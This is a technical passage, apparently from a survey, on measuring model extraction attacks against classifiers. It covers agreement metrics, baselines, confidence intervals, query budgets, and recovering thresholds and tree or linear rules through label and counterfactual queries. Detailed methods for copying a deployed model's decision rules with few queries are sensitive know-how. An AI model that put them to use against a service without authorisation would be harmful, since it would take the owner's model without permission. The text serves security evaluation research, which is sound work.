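If the distance between the models on an input is $\tau$, no class probability differs by more than $\tau$, so their labels can differ only if the target's two highest class probabilities are within $2\tau$ of each other. This bound uses the distance on each input, and a small average distance does not rule out a large distance on some inputs. An average of 0.001 could come from a distance of 0.5 on one input in 500 and zero on the others.

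An evaluator who owns the target can compare probabilities even if the attacker received only labels, but an outsider testing a service that returns only labels can compare only the labels.

### Drawing held-out inputs

A surrogate usually reproduces the answers it learned from, so test inputs must not overlap with the attacker's queries. If a tenth of the test inputs were also queries, a surrogate that agreed with the target on 90% of new inputs would score 91%.

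In *CUTPURSE*, a study of attacks on classifiers of tabular data, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the target on 75% of each dataset's records, used 15% for testing, and drew the attacker's starting inputs from the remaining 10%. When the attacker's data come from outside such a split, overlaps with the target's data are easy to miss. Oliynyk and colleagues advise checking the attacker's data against the target's training and test data. They also advise against using part of a standard test set for the attack, because scores on the rest are hard to compare with published ones.

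Test inputs can also influence the result if they are used to choose the surrogate. Training is partly random, so the same queries can produce many different surrogates. According to Magara and colleagues, an earlier attack called Autolycus was evaluated by training several surrogates and reporting the one that agreed best with the target on the evaluation set. Magara and colleagues instead report the average, which they take over 20 surrogates when the target is a decision tree. If 20 surrogates have an average agreement of 90% with a standard deviation of two points, the best of them will typically score between 93% and 94%.

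Selecting the best test result from any point in training has a similar effect. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MER-Inspector*, train each surrogate for 100 passes through the data and record the highest test-set agreement it reaches. They want to measure the greatest risk to the target's owner, but an attacker has no access to that test set and may not stop training at the same point. An attacker could choose when to stop using a separate validation set, and the evaluator could then test the chosen surrogate on fresh inputs. The target has to label the validation set too, and Oliynyk and colleagues say those queries should ideally count towards the attacker's budget.

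### What a surrogate would score anyway

An agreement score needs a baseline. The simplest baseline is a surrogate that always gives the target's most common label. Its agreement rate is the fraction of inputs to which the target gives that label, whether or not the label is correct.

Suppose the target is a fraud filter that flags 200 of every 10,000 payments. A surrogate that never flags anything agrees with it on 98% of payments. The table compares this surrogate with two others. The cautious surrogate flags 150 payments, including 100 that the target flags. The broad surrogate flags 400 payments, including 190 that the target flags.

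| Surrogate | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Agreement on payments the target flags | Agreement on payments the target passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 98.0% | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Cautious | 98.5% | 0.56 | 50% | 99.5% |
| Broad | 97.8% | 0.62 | 95% | 97.9% |

The broad surrogate has the lowest overall agreement of the three, even though it catches nearly everything the target catches. The last two columns show agreement separately for each label the target gives. These figures are often the most useful to report, especially when the label that matters most is rare. For a target with many classes, an evaluator can report the lowest per-class agreement along with the average over classes.

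*Cohen's kappa* combines the classes in a single number that corrects for how common each label is:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

The observed agreement is $p_o$. The expected agreement $p_e$ is what the two models would have if each kept its own label frequencies but assigned the labels at random. For the cautious surrogate, which flags 1.5% of payments against the target's 2%,

$$p_e = 0.02\times0.015+0.98\times0.985 = 0.9656$$

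and kappa is $(0.985-0.9656)/(1-0.9656)$, or 0.56. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than random assignment.

Kappa does not correct for two models having learned the same task. Suppose two binary classifiers are each right on 95% of inputs, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on

$$0.95^2+0.05^2=90.5\%$$

of inputs. If both labels are equally common, kappa is 0.81, although neither model copied anything from the other.

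With $K$ classes, two wrong models may choose different wrong labels. If each model spreads its errors evenly over the other classes and their accuracies are $a$ and $b$, the expected agreement is

$$ab+\frac{(1-a)(1-b)}{K-1}$$

Jagielski and colleagues attacked a classifier of house-number digits that was 97.36% accurate. A surrogate built with 250 queries was 95.82% accurate. If the two models' errors were independent, they would agree on about 93.3% of images, but they agreed on 96.38%. The surrogate therefore reproduced some of the target's errors, though the models would have agreed on most images anyway because both were accurate.

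Such calculations require the accuracy of both models. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy together with agreement, and note that papers often omit agreement. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between a target's accuracy and the agreement an attack achieved, and they take accuracy as a sign of extraction risk. But two equally accurate models with independent errors agree on a fraction of inputs roughly equal to the square of their accuracy, so agreement would rise with accuracy even without copying.

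Independence is a rough assumption because different models tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, which raises agreement between models that have no connection. A better baseline is a control model that the evaluator trains on the correct labels without querying the target. In the ImageNet experiment described earlier, such a model came within about one point of the surrogate's agreement with the target. If suitable training labels are available, the control should have the same architecture and number of training inputs as the surrogate.

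If the test inputs have known correct answers, the evaluator can also count how many of the target's mistakes the surrogate repeats with the same wrong label. In the example with two 95% accurate binary classifiers, each repeats only 5% of the other's mistakes, whereas a faithful copy would repeat nearly all of them.

### Intervals and rare rules

Suppose two models agree on 2,940 of 3,000 natural inputs, or 98%. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, gives a 95% range of 97.4% to 98.4%. It suits agreement scores because it still works near 100%. The simpler formula $p\pm1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ has a margin of zero when the models never disagree, which would suggest certainty.

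With a perfect score, the evaluator can still put an upper limit on the true disagreement rate $p$. Setting the probability of $n$ matches in a row, $(1-p)^n$, to 5% gives an upper bound of

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With no disagreements on 3,000 inputs, the 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate is about 0.1%. With none on 10,000 inputs, it is 0.03%. The smallest dataset that Magara and colleagues use has 569 records, and 15% of them, about 85, are for evaluation. With no disagreements on those 85 records, the upper bound is 3.5%.

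Rare rules can easily be absent from a test set. A rule that decides one input in 10,000 decides none of 3,000 test inputs with probability

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{3{,}000}\approx 74\%$$

A surrogate that lacks this rule therefore has about a three-in-four chance of getting the same score as if it had the rule. The evaluator needs about 30,000 held-out inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one that triggers the rule. Even then, a single disagreement in 30,000 would give a score of 99.997%, which rounds to 100.00%. Reporting the count, such as "29,999 of 30,000", keeps the disagreement visible.

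An evaluator who knows which groups are rare can sample them separately. Suppose 1% of a lender's applicants have had a recent bankruptcy. A random sample of 3,000 applicants contains about 30 of them, too few to say much. The evaluator could draw 1,000 bankrupt applicants and 2,000 others, measure agreement in each group and weight the results by the groups' real shares. If agreement is 90% among the bankrupt applicants and 99.5% among the others, overall agreement is

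$$0.01\times90\%+0.99\times99.5\%\approx99.4\%$$

The separate 90% shows a problem that the overall figure hides.

Uniform inputs can miss narrow rules even more often than natural inputs do. Suppose a rule applies only when each of six features lies within a particular tenth of its range. Uniform sampling draws each feature independently, so only one input in a million meets all six conditions, and a test with 10,000 uniform inputs has a 99% chance of missing the rule. Natural inputs may still meet all six conditions often, because features tend to vary together.

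The same arithmetic applies to deep trees. The longest path in the spam tree passes through 29 tests. If each test halved the remaining range, the leaf at the end of that path would cover about one in 537 million uniform inputs. Actual splits are uneven, so some deep leaves cover more and others less. Each added feature or condition can shrink a region so much that reaching it soon takes an impractical number of uniform inputs.

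When two surrogates are tested on the same inputs, the comparison should use the inputs on which only one of them agrees with the target. Suppose the first agrees on 2,940 of 3,000 inputs and the second on 2,955, with the second alone agreeing on 25 inputs and the first alone on 10. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 2% of the time, even though their separate confidence intervals overlap.

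All these intervals are for one target and one surrogate. They account for the choice of test inputs but not for variation between repeated attacks. To include that variation in their main comparisons, Magara and colleagues split the data afresh ten times, retrained the target each time and gave the competing attacks the same starting inputs. For their overall results, they averaged each combination of dataset and model type, then bootstrapped intervals by resampling those averages many times with replacement. These intervals suit claims that one attack generally works better than another, but a claim about a particular surrogate needs the interval for its own test inputs.

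### Plotting agreement against queries

An attack that reaches 99% with 100 queries is a different threat from one that needs a million, so evaluators should measure agreement at several query budgets. Tramèr and colleagues did this for a small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters, whose target returned class probabilities:

| Queries | Agreement, test records | Agreement, uniform inputs |
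|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| 4,450 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| 11,125 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

On test records, agreement in the first and last rows differs by less than two percentage points, but disagreement drops from 1.83% to 0.04%, a factor of about 46. A plot of disagreement on a logarithmic scale shows this drop more clearly than a plot of agreement. The curve should start with the baseline that requires no queries, so that readers can see how much the queries added.

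The ranking of attacks can change with the query budget, so a result at one budget may not hold at another. Tramèr and colleagues compared two attacks on linear classifiers that return only labels. Lowd and Meek's older method searches along lines for points on the decision boundary and calculates the weights from them. *Adaptive retraining* repeatedly trains a surrogate and queries points near the surrogate's own boundary. Adaptive retraining did better at fairly low budgets, passing 99% agreement with 827 queries on average. The line searches needed about 2,050 queries on average to work well, but were clearly more efficient from that point on.

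A single budget can also hide the size of an advantage. For the house-number classifier, Jagielski and colleagues compared ordinary training on the target's answers with a method called MixMatch, which also learns from images that the target has not labelled:

| Queries | Agreement, ordinary training | Agreement, MixMatch |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 79.48% | 96.38% |
| 1,000 | 89.87% | 97.45% |
| 4,000 | 94.71% | 97.61% |

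The gap between MixMatch and ordinary training narrows from almost 17 points at 250 queries to about three at 4,000. MixMatch with 250 queries already does better than ordinary training with 4,000. The comparison applies only to attackers with a large supply of unlabelled images. Here the attacker had the target's own training images without their labels.

Such curves are comparable only if evaluators count queries in the same way. Magara and colleagues' attack discards some of the inputs it tries, but these still count towards the query budget because the target had to answer them. They count a query the same whether or not it returns an explanation, so in their comparison an attack that uses explanations gets more information from the same number of queries. Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish the budget, which is the most queries an attacker may make, from the number the attack needs. A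 surrogate may stop improving long before the budget runs out. They also suggest relating the count to the size of the target or its training set, since 50,000 queries might be many for a small model but few for a large one.

### When more queries stop helping

Agreement may level off below 100%, even when surrogates learn from the target's answers on its own training images. Jagielski and colleagues tested this in the experiment mentioned earlier, which used clothing pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset with ten classes.

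Such training starts from random weights and processes the images in random batches. The researchers controlled these two sources of randomness separately and repeated each run ten times. They made the adversarial examples from test images, using the target and the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by a fixed amount (here 25 on a scale of 255) in the direction that increases a model's error.

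| Random choices shared with the target | Test images | Adversarial examples | Uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and batches | 93.7% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Batches only | 93.2% | 65.4% | 60.2% |
| Starting weights only | 93.1% | 65.3% | 59.0% |
| Neither | 93.4% | 67.1% | 60.2% |

Even with identical starting weights and batches, agreement did not reach 100%, because graphics processors do not always carry out calculations in the same order. Sharing the random choices had little effect on agreement on test images and a larger effect on the other inputs.

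The networks were about 90% accurate on test images, so two of them could agree on the right answer for at most about 90% of the images. They agreed on 93.4%, so they must have given the same wrong answer on at least 3.4%. Independent errors spread evenly over ten classes would have produced only about 81% agreement.

Uniformly random inputs have no correct label, and the baseline for agreement depends on how often each network gives each label. If two networks put most random images in the same one or two classes, 60% agreement would be unremarkable.

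Jagielski and colleagues conclude that an attacker with the target's exact training set cannot exceed about 93.4% agreement on test images. That limit is in some doubt because they say in the text that they measured agreement among the ten surrogates, but they label the figures fidelity in the results caption, which normally means agreement with the target. If surrogates disagree with each other on 6.6% of images, they must disagree with the target on at least 3.3% on average, because whenever two surrogates disagree, at least one of them disagrees with the target. The experiment would then prove a limit of 96.7% for the average surrogate, although the real figure may well be lower.

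The result dates from 2020 and concerns one small dataset and one way of training. Zhang and colleagues provide newer figures for a similarly powerful attacker, who has the target's training images, architecture and training settings. They did not repeat the experiment with controlled random choices. For three residual networks, a common type of image classifier, they found:

| Target | Target's accuracy | Highest agreement reached |
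|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 90.94% | 81.35% |
| ResNet32 | 91.66% | 80.88% |
| ResNet44 | 92.41% | 80.31% |

Agreement is more than ten points lower than on Fashion-MNIST, although the targets are about as accurate and the evaluators picked the best point in training. The targets trained for 200 passes through the data and the surrogates for 100, which may explain part of the gap. Agreement falls slightly as accuracy rises, so the strong overall correlation between the two does not hold among these similar networks.

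Neither experiment sets a limit for other kinds of attack. Tramèr and colleagues reached 100% agreement on all tested inputs for many targets by solving equations for the parameters. But when an attack trains a surrogate network on the target's answers, evaluators should train several surrogates and check how often they agree with one another. If they often disagree, repeating the same training with a few more queries may do little to raise agreement with the target.

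### Searching for disagreements

Random sampling finds disagreements only as often as they occur, so it can miss rare ones. An evaluator with access to both models can search for those directly.

For decision trees, the evaluator can find every region of disagreement, or prove that there is none, by testing one input from each overlap between the boxes that the two trees' leaves cover. Two trees with 26 leaves each, the size of one tree that Tramèr and colleagues copied, have at most $26\times26=676$ overlaps.

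A similar search works for finite automata. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moving between a limited number of states, and accepts or rejects the string based on the state it ends in. Suppose the target rejects any string of zeros and ones that contains fifteen ones in a row, and the surrogate accepts everything. About 1.07 in 10,000 random strings of 20 digits contain such a run, so a test on 3,000 of them has a 73% chance of missing the difference.

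The evaluator can search for the disagreement by running both automata side by side and recording each pair of states they reach. The target needs 16 states, which track the current run of ones and whether a run of fifteen has occurred. The surrogate needs one, so there are 16 pairs. The search starts with the shortest strings and skips pairs it has already visited, so it soon reaches fifteen ones in a row. If it had visited every pair without finding a disagreement, the two automata would be equivalent.

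Recurrent neural networks also read strings one symbol at a time, but they store what they have read as a list of real numbers, so there is no short list of states to search. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav therefore group the network's internal states into a finite number of sets. They use an algorithm by Angluin that learns an automaton through membership and equivalence queries. They answer membership queries with the network's labels for the strings, and equivalence queries by comparing the proposed automaton with the rough one that their grouping produces.

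If the two give different labels to some string, the algorithm runs the network on it. If the network's label contradicts the proposed automaton's, the string is a counterexample and the algorithm revises the automaton. Otherwise, the grouping of network states was too coarse, and the algorithm refines it. The search ends when the comparison finds no difference, but this does not prove that the automaton and the network are equivalent, because one group may still contain states that behave differently.

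This method needs the network's internal states, which are available to an evaluator who trained the target but not to an attacker who can only send queries. Khouna and colleagues' attack on trees gets its counterexamples from the service's counterfactual explanations.

For other models, the evaluator can search near the boundary. Magara and colleagues' attack takes two inputs that the target labels differently and repeatedly halves the segment between them, keeping the half whose ends the target labels differently. Eight steps shorten the segment by a factor of 256. The evaluator can do the same and then run the surrogate on the two final endpoints. If the surrogate gives both the same label, it must disagree with the target on at least one of them.

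A surrogate whose boundary is only slightly misplaced will often fail this test, so the evaluator should also locate the surrogate's boundary on the same segment and report the distance between the two boundaries. For complex models such as neural networks, failing to find a disagreement rarely proves that none exists, because such a proof can be computationally infeasible.

The disagreements that a search finds are not a random sample of inputs, so their number can't be used to estimate the agreement rate. A search might find a thousand disagreements in a region with no natural inputs, or a single one that represents 5% of customers. The evaluator can check by describing the region around each disagreement and counting the natural inputs inside it. Among a million past applications, a region that holds one applicant in 10,000 would contain about 100, enough to measure agreement there separately.

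## How to measure recovery of rules and thresholds

An evaluator who has the target's true rules can compare them directly with the surrogate's, rather than infer recovery from agreement. The comparison takes some care, because the same rules can be arranged in many ways and a surrogate can get only part of a rule right.

### Putting both models in a common form

The lender in the earlier example refuses anyone with an income below 30,000, debt above 40% of income or a recent bankruptcy. One decision tree for this policy might test income first, while another tests debt first. The two trees make identical decisions, but a node-by-node comparison would find few matches.

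*Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) removes this difference by rewriting a tree as a simplified Boolean formula, which keeps the tree's logic but not the order of its tests. These formulas can become exponentially large. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) avoids such formulas by comparing the paths of two trees in pairs, and decides in polynomial time whether the trees are equivalent. If they are, the scoring is finished, because querying could not detect any remaining difference.

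If the trees are not equivalent, the evaluator needs to compare them item by item, and one workable way is to list each model's *live* thresholds. A threshold on a feature is live if moving that feature alone across the threshold changes the label of at least one input. In the earlier example, where one rule refuses anyone under 18 and the next refuses anyone under 16, only the threshold of 18 is live. Equivalent models always have the same live thresholds, because the definition depends only on the labels they give.

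To find a tree's live thresholds, the evaluator looks for pairs of leaves whose boxes touch and whose labels differ, and records the feature and value at which the boxes meet. If the service also returns confidence scores, touching leaves with the same label count too if their scores differ.

Ordered rule lists need one more step, which is to add to each rule the condition that no earlier rule applies. In the list "refuse if income is below 30,000; refuse if debt is above 40%; otherwise approve", the debt rule in full is "refuse if income is at least 30,000 and debt is above 40%".

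### Scoring each rule

The evaluator then pairs each of the target's thresholds with at most one of the surrogate's thresholds on the same feature. When a feature has several thresholds, the evaluator chooses the pairing with the smallest total distance. The evaluator also sets a maximum distance for a pair before the attack. Without a maximum, a spurious income threshold of 75,000 could be counted as a recovery of the true threshold of 30,000, with an error of 45,000.

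Suppose an attack on the lender produces a surrogate with three refusal rules: income below 30,500, debt of 40% or more, and less than six months at the current address.

| Target's rule | Surrogate's rule | Feature | Direction | Strictness | Threshold error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if income is below 30,000 | Refuse if income is below 30,500 | Right | Right | Right | 500 | Right |
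| Refuse if debt is above 40% | Refuse if debt is 40% or more | Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Right |
| Refuse if bankrupt in the past 12 months | Missing | – | – | – | – | – |
| None | Refuse if under six months at address | Invented | – | – | – | – |

The surrogate contains two of the target's three rules in some form, and one of its own three rules matches nothing in the target. An average over the cells would hide that the surrogate lacks the bankruptcy rule, which may be the rule the attacker most wanted to learn.

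Direction and outcome are easy to confuse. When a lender can only approve or refuse, "refuse incomes below 30,000" and "approve incomes of 30,000 or above" are the same rule, so the evaluator should phrase every rule as a refusal before scoring it. A surrogate that refuses incomes above 30,000 then clearly has the wrong direction. When the target has more than two options, the outcome needs its own column. If the lender sends recently bankrupt applicants to a human reviewer and the surrogate refuses them, the surrogate has the right feature and threshold but the wrong outcome.

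Strictness determines how a rule treats a value exactly at the threshold. An applicant with debt of exactly 40% passes the lender's rule but fails the surrogate's. If the lender records debt in steps of 0.1 percentage points, "above 40%" means "40.1% or more", and the surrogate's mistake is the same as a threshold error of one step. The evaluator should count it only once, as either a strictness error or a threshold error.

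A mistake of this size can still affect many people, because applicants tend to give round numbers. If 3% of applicants report debt of exactly 40% and pass the lender's other rules, the surrogate wrongly refuses all of them.

### Threshold error and tolerance

The surrogate's income threshold is 500 too high. An applicant or a competitor would want to know the error in the feature's own units, as given here. The evaluator should also express it in steps, where a step is the smallest difference that the service's input can represent. If the application form accepts any whole number, the error is 500 steps.

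The answer changes if the form accepts only multiples of 1,000. The lender approves an income of 30,000 and the surrogate refuses it, so the surrogate is off by one step. A surrogate with a threshold of 29,500 would have no error, because it would refuse 29,000 and approve 30,000, as the lender does. So one threshold can count as exact while another, equally far from the true one, does not.

The share of inputs between the two thresholds completes the report, because it gives the effect on agreement.

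A percentage error is less useful because it depends on where the feature's scale starts. A surrogate that sets an age limit at 19 instead of 18 is off by 5.6%. If the feature were year of birth, the same one-year mistake, using 2007 instead of 2008, would be an error of only 0.05%.

Anyone who claims exact recovery has to say how close a recovered threshold must be to the original to count as exact. The natural tolerance is zero steps, meaning that no permitted input value lies between the two thresholds. Tramèr and colleagues' attack on trees searches for thresholds with a precision $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, so a recovered threshold meets this standard if inputs are recorded in steps of 0.001. When Khouna and colleagues ran the same attack as a comparison for their own, they set $\varepsilon$ to 0.00001 and described the outcome as approximate functional equivalence.

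A tolerance is hard to interpret without the feature's range. Researchers often rescale features before training, and Tramèr and colleagues scaled numeric features to between −1 and 1 for some of their other models. If incomes from 0 to 200,000 were rescaled this way, a tolerance of 0.001 would equal 100 units of income. The evaluator should convert every tolerance back to the original units and set it before seeing the results.

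### Locating a threshold with binary search

An attacker who receives only labels can still find a single threshold quickly. Take a threshold that is a whole number from 1 to 100,000. The attacker prepares an application that passes all the lender's other rules, and knows that the lender refuses it at an income of 0 and approves it at 100,000. The first query sets the income to 50,000. A refusal means that the threshold is higher, and an approval means that it is 50,000 or lower. Each answer halves the range, and because $2^{17} = 131{,}072$ exceeds 100,000, 17 queries are always enough. In general, the search takes

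$$\left\lceil \log_2 \frac{\text{range}}{\text{step}} \right\rceil$$

queries. Greater precision is cheap. Finding the same threshold to the nearest hundredth would take 24 queries.

The method relies on the label changing only once along the line. Suppose a subsidised loan is open only to people who earn at least 30,000 but less than 80,000. An attacker who compares incomes of 0 and 100,000 sees a refusal both times and wrongly concludes that income plays no part. With three thresholds, the two ends have different labels, so the search finds one threshold but misses the other two. In both cases, the attacker can't tell from the answers that any thresholds were missed.

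A coarse scan before the search reduces the risk of missing a band of incomes. Querying every 1,000 from 0 to 100,000 takes 101 queries and catches any band at least 1,000 wide. For the subsidised loan, the scan finds two changes of label, and ten more queries for each change locate the threshold to the nearest whole number, for a total of 121. The evaluator should report the spacing of the scan, since a narrower band could lie between two points.

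Other rules can also hide a threshold. If the test application has an income of 20,000, the lender refuses it at every level of debt, so a search along the debt scale finds no debt threshold. Starting from an approved application avoids this problem for the lender's three rules, but not for a rule that needs two conditions at once, such as refusing self-employed applicants under 25. An attacker who varies age on an employee's application won't find the age threshold. A report that a feature has no threshold should list the applications on which the attacker varied that feature.

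### Path-finding in decision trees

Path-finding, the attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for trees, avoids this weakness by using the label and confidence score together as a leaf's identifier. A leaf is a box, so if both ends of a line lie in the same leaf, every point between them does too. If the identifiers at the two ends differ, a threshold lies between them. The attacker keeps halving every piece of the line whose ends have different identifiers until the pieces are shorter than $\varepsilon$. As long as each leaf has its own identifier, this finds all the thresholds on the line, even when the labels at the two ends are the same.

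Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the method with a small tree that uses an object's size, from 0 to 100, and its colour. The attacker starts with a red object of size 50, which reaches leaf 2. At sizes 0 and 100, a red object reaches leaves 1 and 5. The attacker repeatedly halves the intervals on either side of 50 and finds thresholds at 40 and 60, so leaf 2 accepts sizes above 40 and up to 60. The attacker then returns to size 50 and tries every colour to see which ones also lead to leaf 2. The attacker repeats the procedure from each new leaf found and stops when none are left.

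The attack produces a list of leaves with the exact conditions for reaching each one, which an evaluator can score rule by rule. Tramèr and colleagues prove that the attack visits every leaf if no two leaves share an identifier and the tree never splits a numeric feature into intervals narrower than $\varepsilon$.

The attack also has a top-down version for services that accept applications with blank fields. An input with every field blank stops at the root of the tree. The attacker fills in one field at a time until the input moves to a different node, which shows that the root splits on that feature. The attacker then searches along that feature to find the threshold and repeats the process one level down. BigML made this easier by listing the features that the tree had used for each answer.

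Two of the BigML trees show how much depends on the identifiers. One predicts credit risk from German loan records, and the other uses survey answers to predict how people like their steak.

| Tree and version of the attack | Leaves | Distinct identifiers | Queries | Agreement, test records | Agreement, uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, complete inputs | 26 | 25 | 1,722 | 100.00% | 100.00% |
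| German credit, blanks allowed | 26 | 25 | 1,150 | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Steak survey, complete inputs | 193 | 28 | 3,652 | 92.45% | 86.40% |
| Steak survey, blanks allowed | 193 | 28 | 4,013 | 100.00% | 100.00% |

For the German credit tree, Tramèr and colleagues report that both versions recovered "an exact description of the tree's paths". They could check this because they had trained the tree in one of their own accounts. Their proof did not guarantee exact recovery in this case because two of the tree's leaves shared an identifier.

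The steak tree violates the assumption much more severely, with only 28 identifiers for 193 leaves. With complete inputs, the attack reached only a fraction of the leaves. Allowing blanks in the inputs raised agreement to 100% on every tested input. Tramèr and colleagues call the copy equivalent, but the published evidence for that is the agreement score. A claim of exact recovery should include a count of the copy's leaves and thresholds that match the original's, because test inputs could easily miss a small leaf in a tree with 193 of them.

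### Certifying boxes with counterfactuals

Khouna and colleagues' Tree Reconstruction Attack doesn't need leaf identifiers. It uses counterfactual explanations and produces a certificate along with the copy. The attack keeps a list of boxes still to examine, which at first contains only the whole input space, and repeats these steps:

1. Take a box from the list and ask the target for the label at its centre.
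2. Ask the explanation service for the nearest input inside the box with a different label.
3. If there is one, split the box at the new value of each feature that changed, and add the pieces to the list.
4. If there is none, give the whole box the label of its centre and remove it from the list.

In their example, two features each run from 0 to 1. The first query is the centre, (0.5, 0.5), and the service returns the counterfactual (0.5, 0.4). Only the second feature has changed, so the attack splits the square at 0.4 on that feature. In the upper part, another counterfactual reveals a threshold at 0.7 on the first feature.

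The split falls on a true threshold because the service returns the nearest counterfactual, so moving the changed feature any closer to the centre would restore the centre's label. A single counterfactual therefore gives a threshold exactly, whereas labels alone would require a binary search.

If a box contains no counterfactual, all its inputs have the same label as its centre. The attack finishes when it has settled every box. Because the boxes cover the whole input space, the copy then matches the target everywhere, and the record of unsuccessful searches certifies that match. An attacker who stops early still has a usable tree, because the attack gives unexamined boxes provisional labels. In that case, the evaluator can report the share of natural inputs that fall in certified boxes.

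The certificate depends on the explanation service, which has to let the attacker restrict the search to a box, search that box completely so that "none found" means "none exists", and answer from the same model that makes the decisions. The experiments used OCEAN as the service. OCEAN is a program that works from the full model and finds optimal counterfactuals with a mathematical optimisation solver. Vidal and Ferry point out more generally that exact optimisation can provide formal certificates where heuristic methods cannot, although large problems may be too slow to solve.

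Many explanation tools are heuristic. Khouna and colleagues also used one called DiCE, which returns inputs with a different label but does not guarantee that they are the nearest. A tool like this may find nothing even when a box contains inputs with different labels. An attacker who took that result as proof that the box has only one label would give the whole box that label, and the copy's certificate would be false.

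Even with an exact service, a separate check is needed to tell whether a threshold's inequality is strict (< or ≤). If a tree refuses incomes of 30,000 or less, the nearest refused income to 40,000 is exactly 30,000. But there is no nearest approved income to 20,000, because an approved income can always be closer to 30,000, as with 30,001, 30,000.1 and 30,000.01. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, note that practical systems therefore return the boundary point itself, whichever side it belongs to. One label query at the recovered threshold shows whether that point is approved or refused.

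The number of queries depends mainly on how the thresholds are spread across features. If feature $i$ has $s_i$ thresholds and there are $m$ features, Khouna and colleagues' worst-case count simplifies to

$$2\prod_{i=1}^{m}(s_i+1)-1$$

The product is the number of boxes in a complete grid. The attack needs one query per box to certify the boxes, and one fewer query than there are boxes to find the splits between them. Five features with two thresholds each therefore require at most 485 queries, while twenty features with one threshold each require at most about 2.1 million. Real trees are usually far from the worst case, but Khouna and colleagues found that the attack's advantage over path-finding shrank for large trees on the datasets with the most features.

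### Results on the COMPAS forests

The published results include attacks on random forests that Khouna and colleagues trained on the COMPAS dataset, which contains records of criminal defendants in the United States. The targets are therefore not the commercial COMPAS risk score. Khouna and colleagues compared their attack with two older ones that train a surrogate forest on counterfactuals. They ran each older attack separately with counterfactuals from DiCE and from OCEAN, giving four surrogates for each forest size. The figures are averages over repeated runs.

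| Trees in the forest | Nodes in the forest | Queries for a certified copy | Surrogates with 3,000 queries: agreement, uniform inputs | Surrogates with 3,000 queries: agreement, test records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 73.6 | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 138.8 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 147.6 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
| 75 | 5,691 | 95.2 | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| 100 | 6,855 | 129.6 | 1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |

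The attacks score almost the same on agreement. But a surrogate's score of 1.00 is rounded, so the surrogate could still disagree with the target model on four inputs in every thousand. The certified copy matches the target on every input, provided the explanation service is exact.

The query counts exaggerate the difference in how much work the attacks require. Khouna and colleagues chose 3,000 queries to let the surrogates' performance level off, so 3,000 is not the number those attacks needed. Oksuz and colleagues add that a service may evaluate its model many times to answer one request for an explanation, and they ask researchers to say whether they are counting requests or evaluations.

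On the COMPAS forests, agreement on uniform inputs and on test records never differed by more than 0.02, but on the spam tree the gap was almost 13 points. The COMPAS data have only five features: three with two possible values each and two ordered categories. If each ordered feature had 20 values, there would be just 3,200 possible inputs, and an attacker with 3,000 queries could have seen a large part of them. With so few possible inputs, a uniform sample and a test set are likely to overlap heavily. These results therefore give no reason to expect the two scores to be close on data with dozens of features.

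Oksuz and colleagues prefer uniform inputs when a paper claims to have recovered the target's function, because a test set can miss branches that few real records reach. Uniform inputs can also miss narrow boxes, so comparing the recovered thresholds directly with the true ones gives better evidence when the true ones are available.

The certified copy is a single tree, while the target is a forest. An evaluator can check whether the copy has all the forest's live thresholds, which equivalence guarantees, but not which of the 100 trees a threshold came from, because no query could reveal that. Large forests contain a lot of repetition, which helps explain why the number of queries grew much more slowly than the forests did. Across the forests, the number of queries rose roughly with the number of nodes to the power 0.38, so doubling the nodes added about 30% more queries.

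In most of their experiments, Khouna and colleagues found that the older attacks produced better surrogates with DiCE's counterfactuals than with OCEAN's exact ones. They suggest that DiCE's less precise examples were better training data because they were more varied and did not all lie next to a boundary. An explanation service that makes exact recovery possible may therefore be slightly less helpful to an attacker who only wants high agreement.

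### Recovering a linear rule

A linear classifier has weights instead of thresholds, and its common form is simpler than a tree's. The boundaries $2x_1 - x_2 = 3$ and $4x_1 - 2x_2 = 6$ are the same line, so the boundary determines the weights and constant only up to a common factor. Before comparing two classifiers, the evaluator can scale each set of weights to length one and scale its constant by the same factor. A negative factor would swap the two labels, so the sign has to match as well.

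If the service returns only labels, at most the decision boundary can be recovered. If it returns probabilities, exact recovery must also include the overall size of the weights, which affects how quickly the probability rises near the boundary.

Otto and colleagues show that one counterfactual is enough to recover the boundary of such a model exactly if the service measures straight-line distance. The shortest path from a point to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so the path is parallel to the weight vector. Starting from (3, 0), the nearest point on the line $2x_1 - x_2 = 3$ is (1.8, 0.6). The move is −1.2 on the first feature and 0.6 on the second, which has the same ratio as the weights, 2 to −1. Putting the new point into $2x_1 - x_2$ gives the constant, 3. One label query then shows which class is on each side of the line.

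Other distance measures reveal less per query. Suppose the service minimises the largest change to any single feature. From (3, 0) it returns (2, 1), moving both features by the same amount, which reveals the signs of the weights but not their sizes. A second query at (−1, 1) returns (1, −1), and the line through the two returned points is the boundary. With $p$ features, Otto and colleagues' method normally needs $p+1$ counterfactuals for distances of this kind.

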